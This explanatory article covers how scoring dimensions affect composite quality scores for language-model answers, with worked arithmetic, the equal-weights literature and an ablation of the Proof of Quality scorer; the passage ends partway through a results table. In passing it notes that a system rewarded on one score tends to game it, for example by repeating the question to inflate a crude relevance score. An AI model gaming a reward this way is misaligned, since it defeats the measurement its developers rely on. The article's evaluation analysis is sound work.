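# How adding scoring dimensions can make a quality score worse, and how calibration and pruning repair it

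## What a multi-dimensional scorer is and what it means for it to be right

A multi-dimensional scorer grades a piece of work on several aspects separately and then combines the grades into one number. Teachers mark essays and international bodies rank countries this way. AI developers also use this method to score language models' answers. They grade each answer for accuracy, relevance, and perhaps structure, then use the combined grade to compare models, choose which answer a user sees, or train a model.

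Each aspect with its own score is a *dimension*. The combined number is the *composite score*, usually a weighted sum in which each dimension score is multiplied by a *weight* that expresses how much the dimension should count. Statisticians have long used composite scores to compare countries, and the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) remains a good guide to their pitfalls. It warns that equal weighting is still weighting, since a designer who gives every dimension the same weight has decided, perhaps without thinking about it, that they are all worth the same.

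The *target* is the quality that the score should track, such as how much an answer helps the person who asked. Because nobody can measure the target directly, researchers use a *reference signal*, a measurable stand-in such as human ratings or overlap with a model answer. A composite is right to the extent that it agrees with the target, but researchers can only test it against the reference signal, so a poor reference signal can make a good dimension look bad.

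### A small example

Suppose three answers explain why the sky is blue. Answer A is short and correct. Answer B is correct but vague. Answer C restates the question at length and gets half the physics wrong. Human readers rate them 9, 6 and 3 out of ten.

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rating (reference signal) | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Accuracy (weight 0.4) | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
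| Relevance (weight 0.4) | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Structure (weight 0.2) | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| **Composite score** | **0.78** | **0.58** | **0.40** |
| Relevance, running backwards | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| **Composite with backwards relevance** | **0.54** | **0.50** | **0.64** |

Answer A's composite is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.78, and the three composites rank the answers in the same order as the human ratings. If a crude program instead produces the relevance score by counting how many of the question's words recur in the answer, answer C scores high on relevance because it repeats the question, and answer A scores low because it goes straight to the scattering of light. The worst answer now comes first, even though the weights and the other two scores haven't changed. The composite is now worse than accuracy alone, which still puts all three answers in the right order.

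### Judges and rubrics

An *evaluator* is whatever produces a score, whether a person, a fixed formula like the word counter above, or a language model. A language model used as a judge receives the question, one or more answers and grading instructions, and returns a grade or a preference. This practice spread after *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reported that strong models agreed with people more than 80 per cent of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with each other. That figure somewhat overstates the judges' quality, because some agreement happens by chance. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges, including leading models of April 2026, on the MT-Bench comparisons and found raw agreement of 79 to 85 per cent. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect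 agreement, was only 0.38 to 0.51. On JudgeBench, a set of questions with objectively correct answers, the best judge reached 0.88. Two judges repeated their own verdicts almost perfectly while favouring answers in a particular position, so a judge's consistency is poor evidence that it is right.

A *rubric* is a list of explicit requirements for judging an answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to education. The term now covers anything from a handful of graded dimensions to long lists of yes-or-no requirements, each called a *criterion*. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a typical set: 65 research questions with 931 criteria, about 14 per question, each weighted from 1 for a nice-to-have detail to 3 for a core finding. An answer's score is the total weight of the criteria it meets divided by the total weight of all the criteria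 for that question. This makes the score a composite whose dimensions can only be 0 or 1. Such a sum assumes that every criterion contributes independently of the others, as *ExecRubrics* (2026) points out, but in real lists they often don't.

### Why people add dimensions at all

It is reasonable to score an answer on several dimensions, because one check can miss faults that another would catch. A similarity measure may miss an answer that repeats the same sentence ten times, and a repetition check will miss a fluent but false answer. Different questions also need different checks, so *SaMer* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2025) introduces an evaluator that chooses the dimensions and their weights for each question.

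Separate grades also help explain the overall score. A writer who gets 0.6 for accuracy and 0.5 for structure knows where to start revising, which a single score of 0.58 wouldn't show. This benefit is lost if the writer sees only the composite. The OECD handbook lists a related drawback of composites, which is that they may disguise serious failings in some dimensions.

A system rewarded on a single score will tend to game it by finding where the score is wrong. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) adopts the argument that spreading the reward over independently checkable criteria limits this, since a trick that satisfies one check should fail another. It also requires that no two criteria penalise the same error and that together they leave no gaps. The protection depends on such conditions. In the sky example, a system could easily game the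 composite with backwards relevance by repeating the question.

Splitting a score into criteria doesn't always help the evaluator, because a large omission can be harder to see when each criterion is judged separately. Chen and colleagues cite a finding by Zhang (2026) that, on tasks where completeness matters, judges who read a detailed rubric as a whole did better than judges who worked criterion by criterion.

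### Measures of agreement

Three measures of agreement with the target are common in this field. The *Pearson correlation* is the covariance of two sets of scores divided by the product of their standard deviations. It is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, 0 when there is no linear relation, and −1 when they lie exactly on a falling line. The *Spearman correlation* is the same calculation on the scores' ranks, so it depends only on their order. *Pairwise accuracy* is the share of pairs in which the better answer gets the higher score.

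In the example, accuracy alone has a Pearson correlation of 0.98 with the human ratings, a Spearman correlation of 1 and a pairwise accuracy of three out of three. For the composite with backwards relevance, the figures are −0.69, −0.5 and one out of three. It orders A and B correctly but gets both pairs with C wrong. A real test needs far more than three answers, but these measures are calculated the same way for thousands.

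The measures can disagree. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) compares two invented metrics for translations, one noisy but roughly linear and the other perfectly ordered but curved. The noisy metric has the higher Pearson correlation, and the ordered one has the higher Spearman correlation. Pearson is also sensitive to outliers, and a single extreme point raised the noisy metric's correlation to 0.99. Which measure matters depends on how the score is used, since picking the best of several answers requires only the right order, while applying a pass mark also requires the right level.

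Guessing gives a pairwise accuracy of 50 per cent, but only when there are no ties, and ties are common. In the English-to-German translations that Deutsch and colleagues examined, human scores tied in 53 per cent of pairs. Deutsch and colleagues expect the metric to predict these ties, so a metric that never produces ties cannot exceed 47 per cent on that data. Norman and colleagues drop the pairs that people tied when they compute raw agreement. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives half credit when two answers receive the same score, which keeps chance at 50 per cent. Percentages from studies that treat ties differently are not directly comparable.

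### Four ways a dimension can do harm

A dimension is noise when its scores vary for reasons unrelated to the target, and any weight given to it reorders the answers arbitrarily. Language-model judges add some of this noise themselves. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measured an average flip rate of 13.6 per cent when judges repeated the same judgement at a setting that lets their output vary. Taking the majority of repeated judgements reduces that kind of noise, but it doesn't help when a dimension consistently measures something irrelevant.

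Two dimensions can measure the same thing. That thing then carries their combined weight, and everything else counts for less than the designer intended. In an example from Yang and colleagues about longer opening hours, one answer explains both benefits and drawbacks, while the other mostly makes a recommendation. The second answer is poorer but wins because three overlapping criteria reward its recommendation. Even when the criteria are distinct on paper, an evaluator's grades for them can overlap. In *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), an analysis of 12,000 judgments by the model GPT-4o, the grades for correctness, completeness and style each correlated at about 0.8 with one common factor. Psychologists call such leakage from one grade into another a halo effect, and people show it too. On two sets of school essays, *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that no language-model judge had a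 stronger halo effect than the more halo-prone of the two human raters. Some researchers therefore have the judge consider one criterion at a time, as *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) does in its main runs.

Correlation alone does not prove that two dimensions measure the same thing, though. The OECD handbook mentions an e-business index in which the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website correlated at 0.88. Statistics cannot settle whether those shares measure one thing or two, because that is a question about business.

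A dimension recorded on a much larger scale than the others can dominate the score. Suppose someone records structure in the sky example from 0 to 100 and leaves accuracy and relevance between 0 and 1. Structure then contributes 14, 10 and 12 points to the three answers, while the other two dimensions together can never contribute more than 0.8, so structure determines nearly all of the score despite its weight of 0.2. The usual remedy is to normalise, which means putting all dimensions on a common scale before adding them, either by stretching each to run from 0 to 1 or by giving each the same mean and standard deviation. However, if all answers score between 0.80 and 0.85 on some dimension, stretching spreads those small and possibly accidental differences across the full range from 0 to 1.

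Finally, a dimension can be inverted, so that its score tends to fall as the target rises, even though its designer intended the opposite. For a single criterion, the matching quantity is its *edge*, which is how far its verdict favours the truly better of two answers. An inverted criterion has a negative edge. More data will not average this error out, because it recurs in new cases. The European Commission's *Your 10-Step Pocket Guide to Composite Indicators & Scoreboards* advises designers to adjust every indicator so that higher means better. This works when the direction is known in advance, as with unemployment, but not when everyone wrongly believes that a relevance score already points the right way.

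The guide also recommends checking for indicators whose correlation with the composite is below −0.3. In the sky example, this check flags accuracy, the good dimension, which correlates at −0.54. It misses relevance, which runs backwards but correlates at +0.82 because it dominates the composite. Identifying the backwards dimension requires a reference signal from outside the composite, because comparisons within it cannot show which part is reversed.

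### Three things called calibration

Writers on this subject use the word "calibration" for three different repairs, and much confusion follows from it.

The most common use is calibration of scores, which means learning a map from raw scores to the scale of the reference signal. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a jury of language models graded diagnoses more strictly than a panel of experts. The researchers fitted an isotonic regression, the best-fitting curve that never goes down, and the jury's average then matched the panel's. The correction also narrowed the jury's range, because it raised the grades while the maximum stayed at 5.

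Such a map corrects the level of the scores but doesn't change their order. *Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) tested 17 calibration methods with four judges and five datasets. Fourteen brought the scores significantly closer to human ratings, but the median Spearman correlation stayed at 0.494. This has to be true of maps that never decrease, because they cannot put a lower-scored answer above a higher-scored one. A map that also uses other information can change the order. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) added answer length, which judges tend to reward for its own sake, and ranked more accurately.

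Calibrating weights means using a reference signal to adjust how much each dimension score counts, without changing the scores themselves. *PoQ-Judge* (2026) uses the word in this sense. When only a small share of cases have trusted reference scores, those scores serve as *anchors* for correcting the weights. Yang and colleagues also change weights, but their method is not calibration because it bases the weights on a language model's assessment of which criteria matter more, without a reference signal.

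"Calibrated" can also mean that dimensions have been removed. *A Multi-Dimensional Quality Scoring Framework for Decentralized LLM Inference* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for its default composite with two dimensions removed and the other weights scaled up to compensate. *Pruning* is the clearer word for removing a dimension permanently, whereas *gating* switches a dimension off only while it fails a reliability test.

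The distinction matters most for inverted dimensions, because no increasing rescaling of a single dimension can correct its direction. Squaring the backwards relevance scores turns 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 into 0.04, 0.16 and 0.64. Answer C still has the highest relevance score and still ranks first. Rescaling may shrink a dimension's influence, which can change the composite's order, but the dimension still gives worse answers higher scores. An isotonic regression of the human ratings on backwards relevance gives a flat line at 6, because the fitted curve cannot decrease and the ratings only fall as the relevance score rises. The flat line removes the dimension's effect on the ranking, as pruning would, and accuracy and structure restore the order A, B, C.

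To use the information in an inverted dimension, we have to reverse it, either by giving it a negative weight or by subtracting each score from 1. Subtracting restores the scores 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, and therefore the original composite. Reversing is safe only if the dimension is inverted on every kind of question. If it is inverted on one kind but correct on another, reversing it fixes the scores for the first kind and makes them wrong for the second.

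## The arithmetic of adding a dimension

In the sky example, the composite agreed with the human ratings less well than accuracy alone did, because relevance had a lot of weight and tended to be higher where the human ratings were lower. A short formula predicts how much a new dimension will improve or worsen a composite. Its four inputs are how well the existing composite agrees with the target, how well the new dimension agrees with it, how much the two overlap, and how much weight the new dimension gets. Less obviously, a dimension that correlates positively with the target can still make the composite worse, and one that correlates negatively can still improve it.

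### The formula

The existing composite S, the new dimension D and the target T are each scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The correlation of S with T is r, the correlation of D with T is ρ (rho), and the correlation of D with S is c. Adding D with weight w gives the new composite S + wD.

On this scale covariances equal correlations, so the covariance of the new composite with the target is r + wρ. The variance of the new composite has three parts: 1 from S, w² from D, and 2wc from the overlap between them. Since a Pearson correlation is a covariance divided by both standard deviations, and T has a standard deviation of 1, the new agreement with the target is

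(r + wρ) / √(1 + w² + 2wc)

The sky example provides a check of the formula. Accuracy and structure, weighted 0.4 and 0.2, form a composite that correlates at 0.92 with the human ratings. Backwards relevance correlates at −0.98 with the ratings and at −0.84 with that composite. Its weight is 0.4, but its scores spread four times as widely as the composite's, so w is 1.61 on the standardised scale. With unrounded inputs, the formula gives −0.69, which matches the full composite's correlation with the ratings.

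To check whether D should get any positive weight, we can consider a tiny w. The w² term is then negligible, and the agreement changes by about w × (ρ − rc). A small positive weight therefore raises the agreement exactly when ρ is greater than rc.

If D were only a noisy copy of the composite, its correlation with the target would be rc. For example, when r is 0.75, a copy that correlates at 0.6 with the composite will correlate at 0.45 with the target, even though it contains no new information. A dimension gets a positive weight only if its correlation with the target, ρ, is higher than rc. The difference ρ − rc is the covariance between the target and the part of D that the composite can't predict.

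Passing this test does not justify a large weight. The best weight is (ρ − rc) / (r − ρc). When D is less informative than S, a weight of 2r(ρ − rc) / (r² − ρ²) cancels the benefit, and any larger weight makes the composite worse than S alone.

### Worked cases

Each case below starts from a composite whose agreement with the target is 0.75. The last column converts agreement (r) into pairwise accuracy, assuming that scores follow a bell curve. Hogarth and Karelaia (2004), in *Ignoring Information in Binary Choice with Continuous Variables*, derive this accuracy as an integral, which equals ½ + arcsin(r)/π.

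| Added dimension | ρ | c | r × c | Weight w | New agreement | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | | 0 | 0.75 | 77% |
| Overlapping | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.59 | 70% |
| Independent | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.74 | 77% |
| Independent, lighter | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.81 | 80% |
| Inverted | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.15 | 1 | 0.28 | 59% |
| Inverted, then reversed | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 1 | 0.74 | 77% |
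| Inverted, then reversed, lighter | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.79 | 79% |
| Suppressor | −0.3 | −0.6 | −0.45 | 0.2 | 0.77 | 78% |

A hypothetical thoroughness score illustrates the overlapping dimension. Readers like thorough answers somewhat, so the score correlates at 0.3 with the target. But it also correlates at 0.6 with the existing composite, which already favours long answers. Because 0.3 is below the threshold of 0.45, any positive weight reduces the composite's agreement with the target, and a weight of 1 reduces it to 0.59. A developer who checks only that each dimension correlates positively with human ratings would accept this one.

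The independent dimension tracks the target no better than thoroughness does, but its information isn't already in the composite. Adding it at its best weight of 0.4 raises the agreement to 0.81, while a weight of 1 slightly lowers the agreement. At that weight, a weak dimension counts as much as a strong composite.

A weight of 1 is drastic because it makes D count as much as the whole of S. In a composite of four equally weighted and uncorrelated dimensions, a fifth with the same weight has a w of only 0.5, because the sum of the first four has a standard deviation of 2. At that weight, agreement is 0.80 with the independent dimension. The inverted dimension still lowers it sharply, to 0.54.

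At a weight of 1, the inverted dimension lowers the agreement to 0.28. Dropping it restores the agreement to 0.75, while reversing it at the same weight gives 0.74. Reversing it and using the best weight gives only 0.79. Most of the benefit comes from removing the dimension, and gaining the further 0.04 requires knowing both the direction and roughly the right weight. That gain seems too small to justify the risk if there is any doubt that the dimension is inverted on every kind of question.

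### Suppressor variables

The suppressor in the table is brevity, which is the thoroughness score reversed. Better answers tend to be longer, so brevity correlates at −0.3 with the target, and any simple check for inverted dimensions would flag it. Yet adding it with a weight of 0.2 raises the agreement from 0.75 to 0.77, because the composite overvalues length and a small reward for brevity corrects for that. The benefit disappears at a weight of about 0.48, and a weight of 1 would lower the agreement to 0.50.

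Statisticians call a variable that improves a prediction in this way a suppressor, because it suppresses something irrelevant in the other variables. *Suppression Situations in Psychological Research* (1991) recounts that Paul Horst noticed in 1941 that a variable could have no correlation with the outcome and still improve the prediction. Horst's example concerned pilots. A written test of mechanical ability partly measures how well candidates read, so subtracting some of their verbal score leaves a purer measure of mechanical ability. In the formula, if ρ is 0, c is 0.5 and r is 0.75, a weight of −0.5 raises the agreement to 0.87, even though the added variable is uncorrelated with the target.

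The same inequality appears in regression, the standard method of fitting weights to data. Statistical Horizons, a statistics training company, gives an example with two variables that correlate at 0.40 and 0.20 with an outcome and at 0.60 with each other. The stronger variable gets a weight of 0.44, which is more than its correlation with the outcome. The weaker one gets −0.06 despite its positive correlation, because 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24, which is more than 0.20.

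A variable can also correlate negatively with an outcome because of other variables it is correlated with. *Suppressor Effects*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Notre Dame, gives the example of Head Start, the American preschool programme for poor children. Children who attend do worse at school than children who don't, because they are poorer, even though the programme helps them. Among children from similar backgrounds, the correlation would be positive.

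So whether a dimension belongs in the composite depends on the other dimensions as well as on its own correlation with the target. If a developer corrects the composite's bias toward long answers, brevity is no longer needed to offset it and becomes an ordinary inverted dimension.

### The best weights

The formula extends to any number of dimensions. Let C be the matrix of correlations among the standardised dimensions, and let p be the vector of their correlations with the target. A composite with weights w has agreement wᵀp / √(wᵀCw), which is highest when w is proportional to C⁻¹p. Multiplying by C⁻¹ discounts each dimension for what the others already cover. With only S and D, the best weights are proportional to r − ρc and ρ − rc, so D's weight is again positive only when ρ is greater than rc.

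If a designer knew these weights, an extra dimension could never lower the agreement, because the designer could always give it a weight of zero. Even the overlapping thoroughness score would help, since giving it a weight of −0.26 raises the agreement to 0.77. All the harm in the table therefore comes from using the wrong weights. But nobody knows C and p exactly. A designer has to estimate them from cases with reference scores, and when there are few such cases, the estimate of ρ − rc can easily have the wrong sign.

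Regression finds the weights that best fit the available cases, including their random variation, so it can be less accurate on new cases. Hogarth and Karelaia generated sets of 20 cases, fitted weights on ten cases from each set, and tested those weights on the other ten. In one condition with five nearly uncorrelated variables, regression picked the better of two options 75 per cent of the time on the cases used for fitting and 62 per cent on the new ones. Equal weights picked the better option 66 per cent of the time on both.

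The blog post *Notes on "The Superiority of Simple Alternatives to Regression"* (Minimally Sufficient, 2018) attributes this to the bias-variance trade-off. Equal weights are biased, since the true weights are almost never equal, but they have no variance because they don't depend on the sample. When data are few and noisy, the variance of fitted weights can easily add more error than the bias of equal ones. With enough good data, fitted weights do better.

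### Why equal weights do so well

The psychologist Robyn Dawes made the best-known case for crude weights in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). Dawes calls a weighted sum "improper" when its weights come from intuition, chance or a decision to make them all equal. The table below shows correlations between predictions and outcomes from studies that Dawes and Bernard Corrigan summarised in 1974. One row has two figures for judges because two groups of judges predicted the same students' grades.

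| Outcome | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression on new cases | Best weights in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Students' first-year grades | 0.33 and 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Values assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | | 0.97 |

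Equal weights predicted better than the judges every time. They also predicted grades and faculty ratings better than regression did, but did clearly worse than regression on psychiatric diagnosis, where there were 861 patients for 11 scores, or 78 patients per score. The grades study had 90 students for ten variables, or nine students per variable. Dawes reports that fitted weights need about 15 to 20 cases per variable before they do better than equal weights on new cases, though the exact number depends on how predictable the outcome is and how the variables overlap.

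The ellipse study shows that a plain sum can work well even when it is the wrong formula. The experimenters calculated each ellipse's value by multiplying its size, eccentricity and greyness in pairs and adding the products. A plain sum of the three properties correlated at 0.97 with this value, because the value rises with each property.

Dawes borrows the term "flat maximum" to explain this. Agreement hardly changes as the weights vary around their best values. The independent dimension in the earlier table has a best weight of 0.4, which gives an agreement of 0.81, but any weight between 0.2 and 0.7 gives about 0.79 or better. A weight of −0.4, which is the right size with the wrong sign, lowers agreement to 0.58.

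*Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models* (Wainer, 1976) estimates the loss from using equal weights. Suppose that the dimensions are uncorrelated and standardised, that their true weights are uniformly distributed between 0.25 and 0.75, and that the designer sets every weight to 0.5. Each dimension then adds to the loss the square of the gap between its true weight and 0.5, as a share of the target's variance. Wainer puts the expected total at less than k/96 for k dimensions. This appears to be a slip, since the average squared gap over that range is 1/48, which makes the expected total k/48. For three dimensions, the expected loss is about 6 per cent of the variance instead of 3, which is still small enough for the argument to hold.

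An older theorem, in Wilks's *Weighting Systems for Linear Functions of Correlated Variables* (1938), goes further. According to Wainer's summary, virtually any combination of a large number of positively correlated variables will yield the same prediction. Dawes notes that even with just two unrelated variables, X and Y, the combinations X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate at 0.80. If X and Y correlate at 0.5, that rises to 0.93. *In Top-Down Decisions, Weighting Variables Does Not Matter* (1998) concludes that the choice of weights barely affects who comes top.

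However, Wilks's theorem guarantees only that two composites will agree with each other, not that either will match the quality they are meant to measure. Twenty dimensions that all measure fluency will produce nearly the same fluency ranking under any positive weights.

### Where equal weights fail even with the right signs

With equal weights, the general formula simplifies to one that Hogarth and Karelaia use. The composite's agreement with the target equals the dimensions' average correlation with the target, multiplied by √(k / (1 + (k − 1)c̄)), where k is the number of dimensions and c̄ is their average correlation with each other. Four dimensions that each correlate at 0.4 with the target reach 0.80 if they are uncorrelated with each other. If they correlate at 0.5 with each other, they reach only 0.51, and adding more dimensions of the same kind cannot raise the composite above 0.57.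 Hogarth had used the same formula in 1978 for averages of expert opinions. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* recounts his finding that a new expert is worth more if adding them lowers the average correlation among the experts. Similar logic applies to majority votes.

The best single dimension can therefore beat an equally weighted composite, even when every dimension in the composite is good and positively related to quality. This happens when one dimension is much better than the rest and they are all correlated. Hogarth and Karelaia simulated choices using five variables with an average correlation of 0.6. When the variables differed most in how good they were, the best one alone picked the better option in 80 per cent of new cases, against 67 per cent for equal weights. When the variables were nearly unrelated, equal weights got up to 82 per cent and the best single variable 72.

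Equal weights have a different problem when good qualities trade off against each other. McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, points out that someone comparing serious options has usually discarded those that are worse in every respect, so the remaining options that are better on one dimension tend to be worse on another. Among eight cars left after such a comparison, quality and cheapness correlated at −0.87. If two dimensions correlate at −0.93 and a buyer's true weights are 0.75 and 0.25, equal weights explain only about 12 per cent of the variance in that buyer's preferences. Ignoring the less important dimension would work better. The same problem could arise when an evaluator compares only strong answers, where the more complete answers are less brief.

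Dawes and McClelland both discuss the choice of a bullet for the Denver police in 1974. Ballistics experts rated bullets for stopping power, risk of serious injury and risk to bystanders. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so the researchers Hammond and Adelman suggested equal ones, and the city council accepted a bullet that stopped people more effectively than the standard one and injured them less. Dawes counts this as a success for equal weights. McClelland observes that stopping power and harmlessness correlated at −0.98, and that weights matter most when the correlation is strongly negative.

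McClelland has the stronger argument. By Dawes's own account, the two kinds of risk were almost perfectly confounded, so "equal" weights in effect gave harm two-thirds of the total weight. Dawes also concedes in a footnote that all but eight bullets were inferior to some other bullet, and that any weighting would have led to one of those eight. The result probably came mostly from identifying the right dimensions and rating the bullets on them.

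### The assumption that inversion breaks

All these results assume that the designer knows whether each variable correlates positively or negatively with the outcome. Dawes and Corrigan chose the sizes of their "random" weights at random, but fixed the signs beforehand so that every variable would correlate positively with the outcome. If they had drawn the signs at random too, each set of weights would have been as likely as the same set with every sign reversed, which has the opposite correlation, so the average correlation would have been zero.

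Wilks's theorem needs the same assumption, because X + Y and X − Y have zero correlation when X and Y are standardised, however closely X and Y are related. In Wainer's calculation, giving a dimension a weight of +0.5 when its true weight is −0.5 produces an error of 1, and the squared error is sixteen times the largest his theorem allows for one dimension. Wainer therefore tells designers not to use a variable whose direction they don't know.

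An equally weighted composite of three uncorrelated dimensions, each correlating at 0.5 with the target, correlates with the target at 0.87. Inverting one dimension lowers this to 0.29, whereas dropping it leaves 0.71. The damage is smaller with more dimensions. With ten uncorrelated dimensions that each correlate at 0.25 with the target, inverting one lowers the composite's correlation from 0.79 to 0.63, whereas dropping it gives 0.75.

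Dawes thought that people could supply the missing knowledge. Experts are good at choosing which features to look at and knowing whether each one should raise or lower the prediction, but they are bad at combining them. Dawes describes a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease that supports both claims. Doctors coded features of each patient's biopsy and then rated the overall severity. The overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, and in some cases higher severity ratings went with longer survival. But a regression that combined the features the same doctors had coded did predict survival.

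This division of labour worked because Dawes used variables such as test scores and past grades, whose direction is hardly in doubt. A score that a program computes and a developer labels "relevance" may not rise with relevance, because the label only describes what the developer hoped to measure. Dawes also requires the direction of each variable's relationship with the outcome to stay the same whatever the values of the other variables. A dimension that is inverted on only some kinds of question fails this condition.

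### How test makers check direction

Psychologists who write questionnaires routinely account for the direction of each item. An anxiety questionnaire might include "I worry a lot" and "I feel calm", with answers from 1 to 5. "I feel calm" is *reverse-keyed*, which means that the scorer subtracts the answer from 6 before adding it to the total, so that a high total always means more anxiety. Wainer quotes the psychometrician Bert Green as saying that test makers since the Army Alpha, the American army's intelligence test of the First World War, have scored every item in the positive direction, discarded the poor ones and added up the rest.

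If the scorer forgets to reverse "I feel calm", its score will fall as the others rise. Test makers look for this with the *corrected item-total correlation*, which is the correlation between one item and the sum of all the others. *Item-Score Reliability as a Selection Tool in Test Construction* treats it as the benchmark for other ways of choosing items. The item is left out of the sum because it always correlates with a total that contains it. In the sky example, leaving it out changes the correlation for backwards relevance from +0.82 to −0.84.

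But accuracy, the good dimension, correlates at −0.86 with the weighted sum of the other two, so this check would flag it too. A reversed item is easy to spot on a 20-item questionnaire when the other 19 items point the right way. A composite with three or four dimensions has no such reliable majority, so its designer still needs an outside reference signal.

Test makers have long used the two correlations together. Gleser and DuBois (1951), in *A Successive Approximation Method of Maximizing Test Validity*, divide each item's correlation with the outcome by its correlation with the total, and keep the item if this ratio exceeds the whole test's correlation with the outcome. For an item that correlates positively with the total, this is equivalent to requiring ρ > rc. For yes-or-no criteria in a rubric, an error bound based on their edges serves a similar purpose.

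Gleser and DuBois recalculate the ratios after each round of changes, because removing an item changes r for the whole test and c for every remaining item. Webster's *Maximizing Test Validity by Item Selection* (1956) derives the exact condition under which discarding several items together improves a test. Judging items one at a time can mislead. If two dimensions measure the same thing, a designer could drop either one without much loss, but dropping both would remove that thing from the composite.

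## An ablation study on logged answers: the Proof of Quality composite

In March 2026, Tian and colleagues published an experiment in which a composite with two inverted dimensions did much worse than its best part. They scored 2,000 stored language model answers on six dimensions and combined the scores using default weights. The composite correlated at 0.513 with the reference signal, while the best single evaluator reached 0.754. The team then ran an *ablation study*, recomputing the result with parts removed to see what each part contributed. Removing the two inverted dimensions raised the correlation to 0.760.

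### Proof of Quality

The scorer was built for a decentralised network, where independent operators run language models on their own machines and earn money for the answers. The user can't see which model produced an answer, so an operator can save money by running a cheaper model than the one promised. Cryptographic proofs can in principle show that the right model ran, but they are far too slow for large models.

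*Proof of Quality* (Zhang, Rao and colleagues, 2024) proposed checking the answer instead of the computation. An operator's model answers a question, and several evaluators independently score the question and answer with small models that run in a fraction of a second. The network averages their scores and pays the operator more for a higher average. To stop lazy evaluators from copying, each one first publishes its score encrypted and reveals the key only when enough scores have come in.

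Tian's team has published four papers on this idea, in December 2025 and in January, March and June 2026. The January paper, *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2026), sets out the payment rules. Each evaluator gives a score s between 0 and 10, and the network combines these into a consensus score c. The operator's pay rises with c and falls with the time its model takes, with a penalty if c is below a threshold. An evaluator is paid according to how close its score is to the consensus, measured as 1 − |s − c|/10, minus a charge for slowness.

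Neither payment depends on a reference signal. If most evaluators make the same mistake, the network pays for wrong answers, and an evaluator that scores correctly earns less than those that make the mistake.

These rules do little to remove an inverted evaluator. One of the five evaluators in the January paper correlated at −0.487 with the reference signal. Its scores were on average 0.21 away from the consensus on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.09 to 0.10 for the other four. It earned about 0.50 per job and the others about 0.90, but the published figures imply that about 0.3 of that gap was a penalty for being slow. A fast inverted evaluator would have earned nearly 0.8.

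The January paper also tests trust weights, which give more influence to evaluators that stay close to the consensus. An evaluator's weight grows whenever its distance from the consensus is below 0.5, so the inverted evaluator's weight would typically have grown. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that the weights tend to rise to their maximum, and that evaluators are compared with a consensus they helped produce. Payment rules of this kind can't repair a bad score, so the March study focuses on the score itself.

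### The six dimensions

The table shows the default weights and each dimension's Pearson correlation with the reference signal, where the March study reports one.

| Dimension | Default weight | All answers | Question answering | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic quality | 0.25 | 0.733 | 0.863 | 0.433 |
| Structure quality | 0.20 | 0.466 | | |
| Model prior | 0.15 | | | |
| Query-output alignment | 0.15 | −0.437 | −0.571 | 0.102 |
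| Evaluator agreement | 0.15 | −0.384 | −0.553 | 0.188 |
| Cost-efficiency prior | 0.10 | | | |

Semantic quality measures how close an answer is in meaning to a reference answer. A small model turns each text into a list of numbers, giving similar lists to texts with similar meanings. The score is the similarity of the two lists. Structure quality checks length, format and repetition.

The two priors depend only on which model wrote the answer, so all answers from the same model get the same priors. The model prior is a rating of that model based on people's preferences, and the cost-efficiency prior reflects how much quality the model usually delivers for its cost.

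Query-output alignment is meant to measure whether the answer does what was asked. It uses a model trained on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The evaluator agreement score is higher when the evaluators' scores are closer together, on the theory that agreement indicates confidence.

Both of these dimensions correlated negatively with the reference signal, although they seem sensible to reward and together carry 30 per cent of the weight.

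The 2,000 answers appear to be the ones in the January paper, because the March paper's semantic quality score matches one of the January paper's evaluators to three decimals on all four correlations that both papers report. Five small open models, with 1.1 to 3.8 billion parameters, each answered 200 questions and summarised 200 news articles. The questions came from SQuAD, a dataset in which the answer is a short phrase in a given paragraph, and the articles came from CNN and the Daily Mail. The reference signal was the word overlap between each answer and a reference answer.

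### What each removal did

The next table lists all the variants in the March study, with the best single evaluator and the median of the five evaluators for comparison. The second column gives the share of the weight on the two inverted dimensions, calculated from the default weights.

| Score | Weight on the inverted pair | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without alignment and agreement | 0% | 0.760 | 0.800 |
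| *Best single evaluator* | | 0.754 | 0.806 |
| *Median of the evaluators* | | 0.749 | 0.801 |
| Semantic quality only | 0% | 0.733 | 0.776 |
| Without alignment | 18% | 0.677 | 0.778 |
| Without agreement | 18% | 0.626 | 0.727 |
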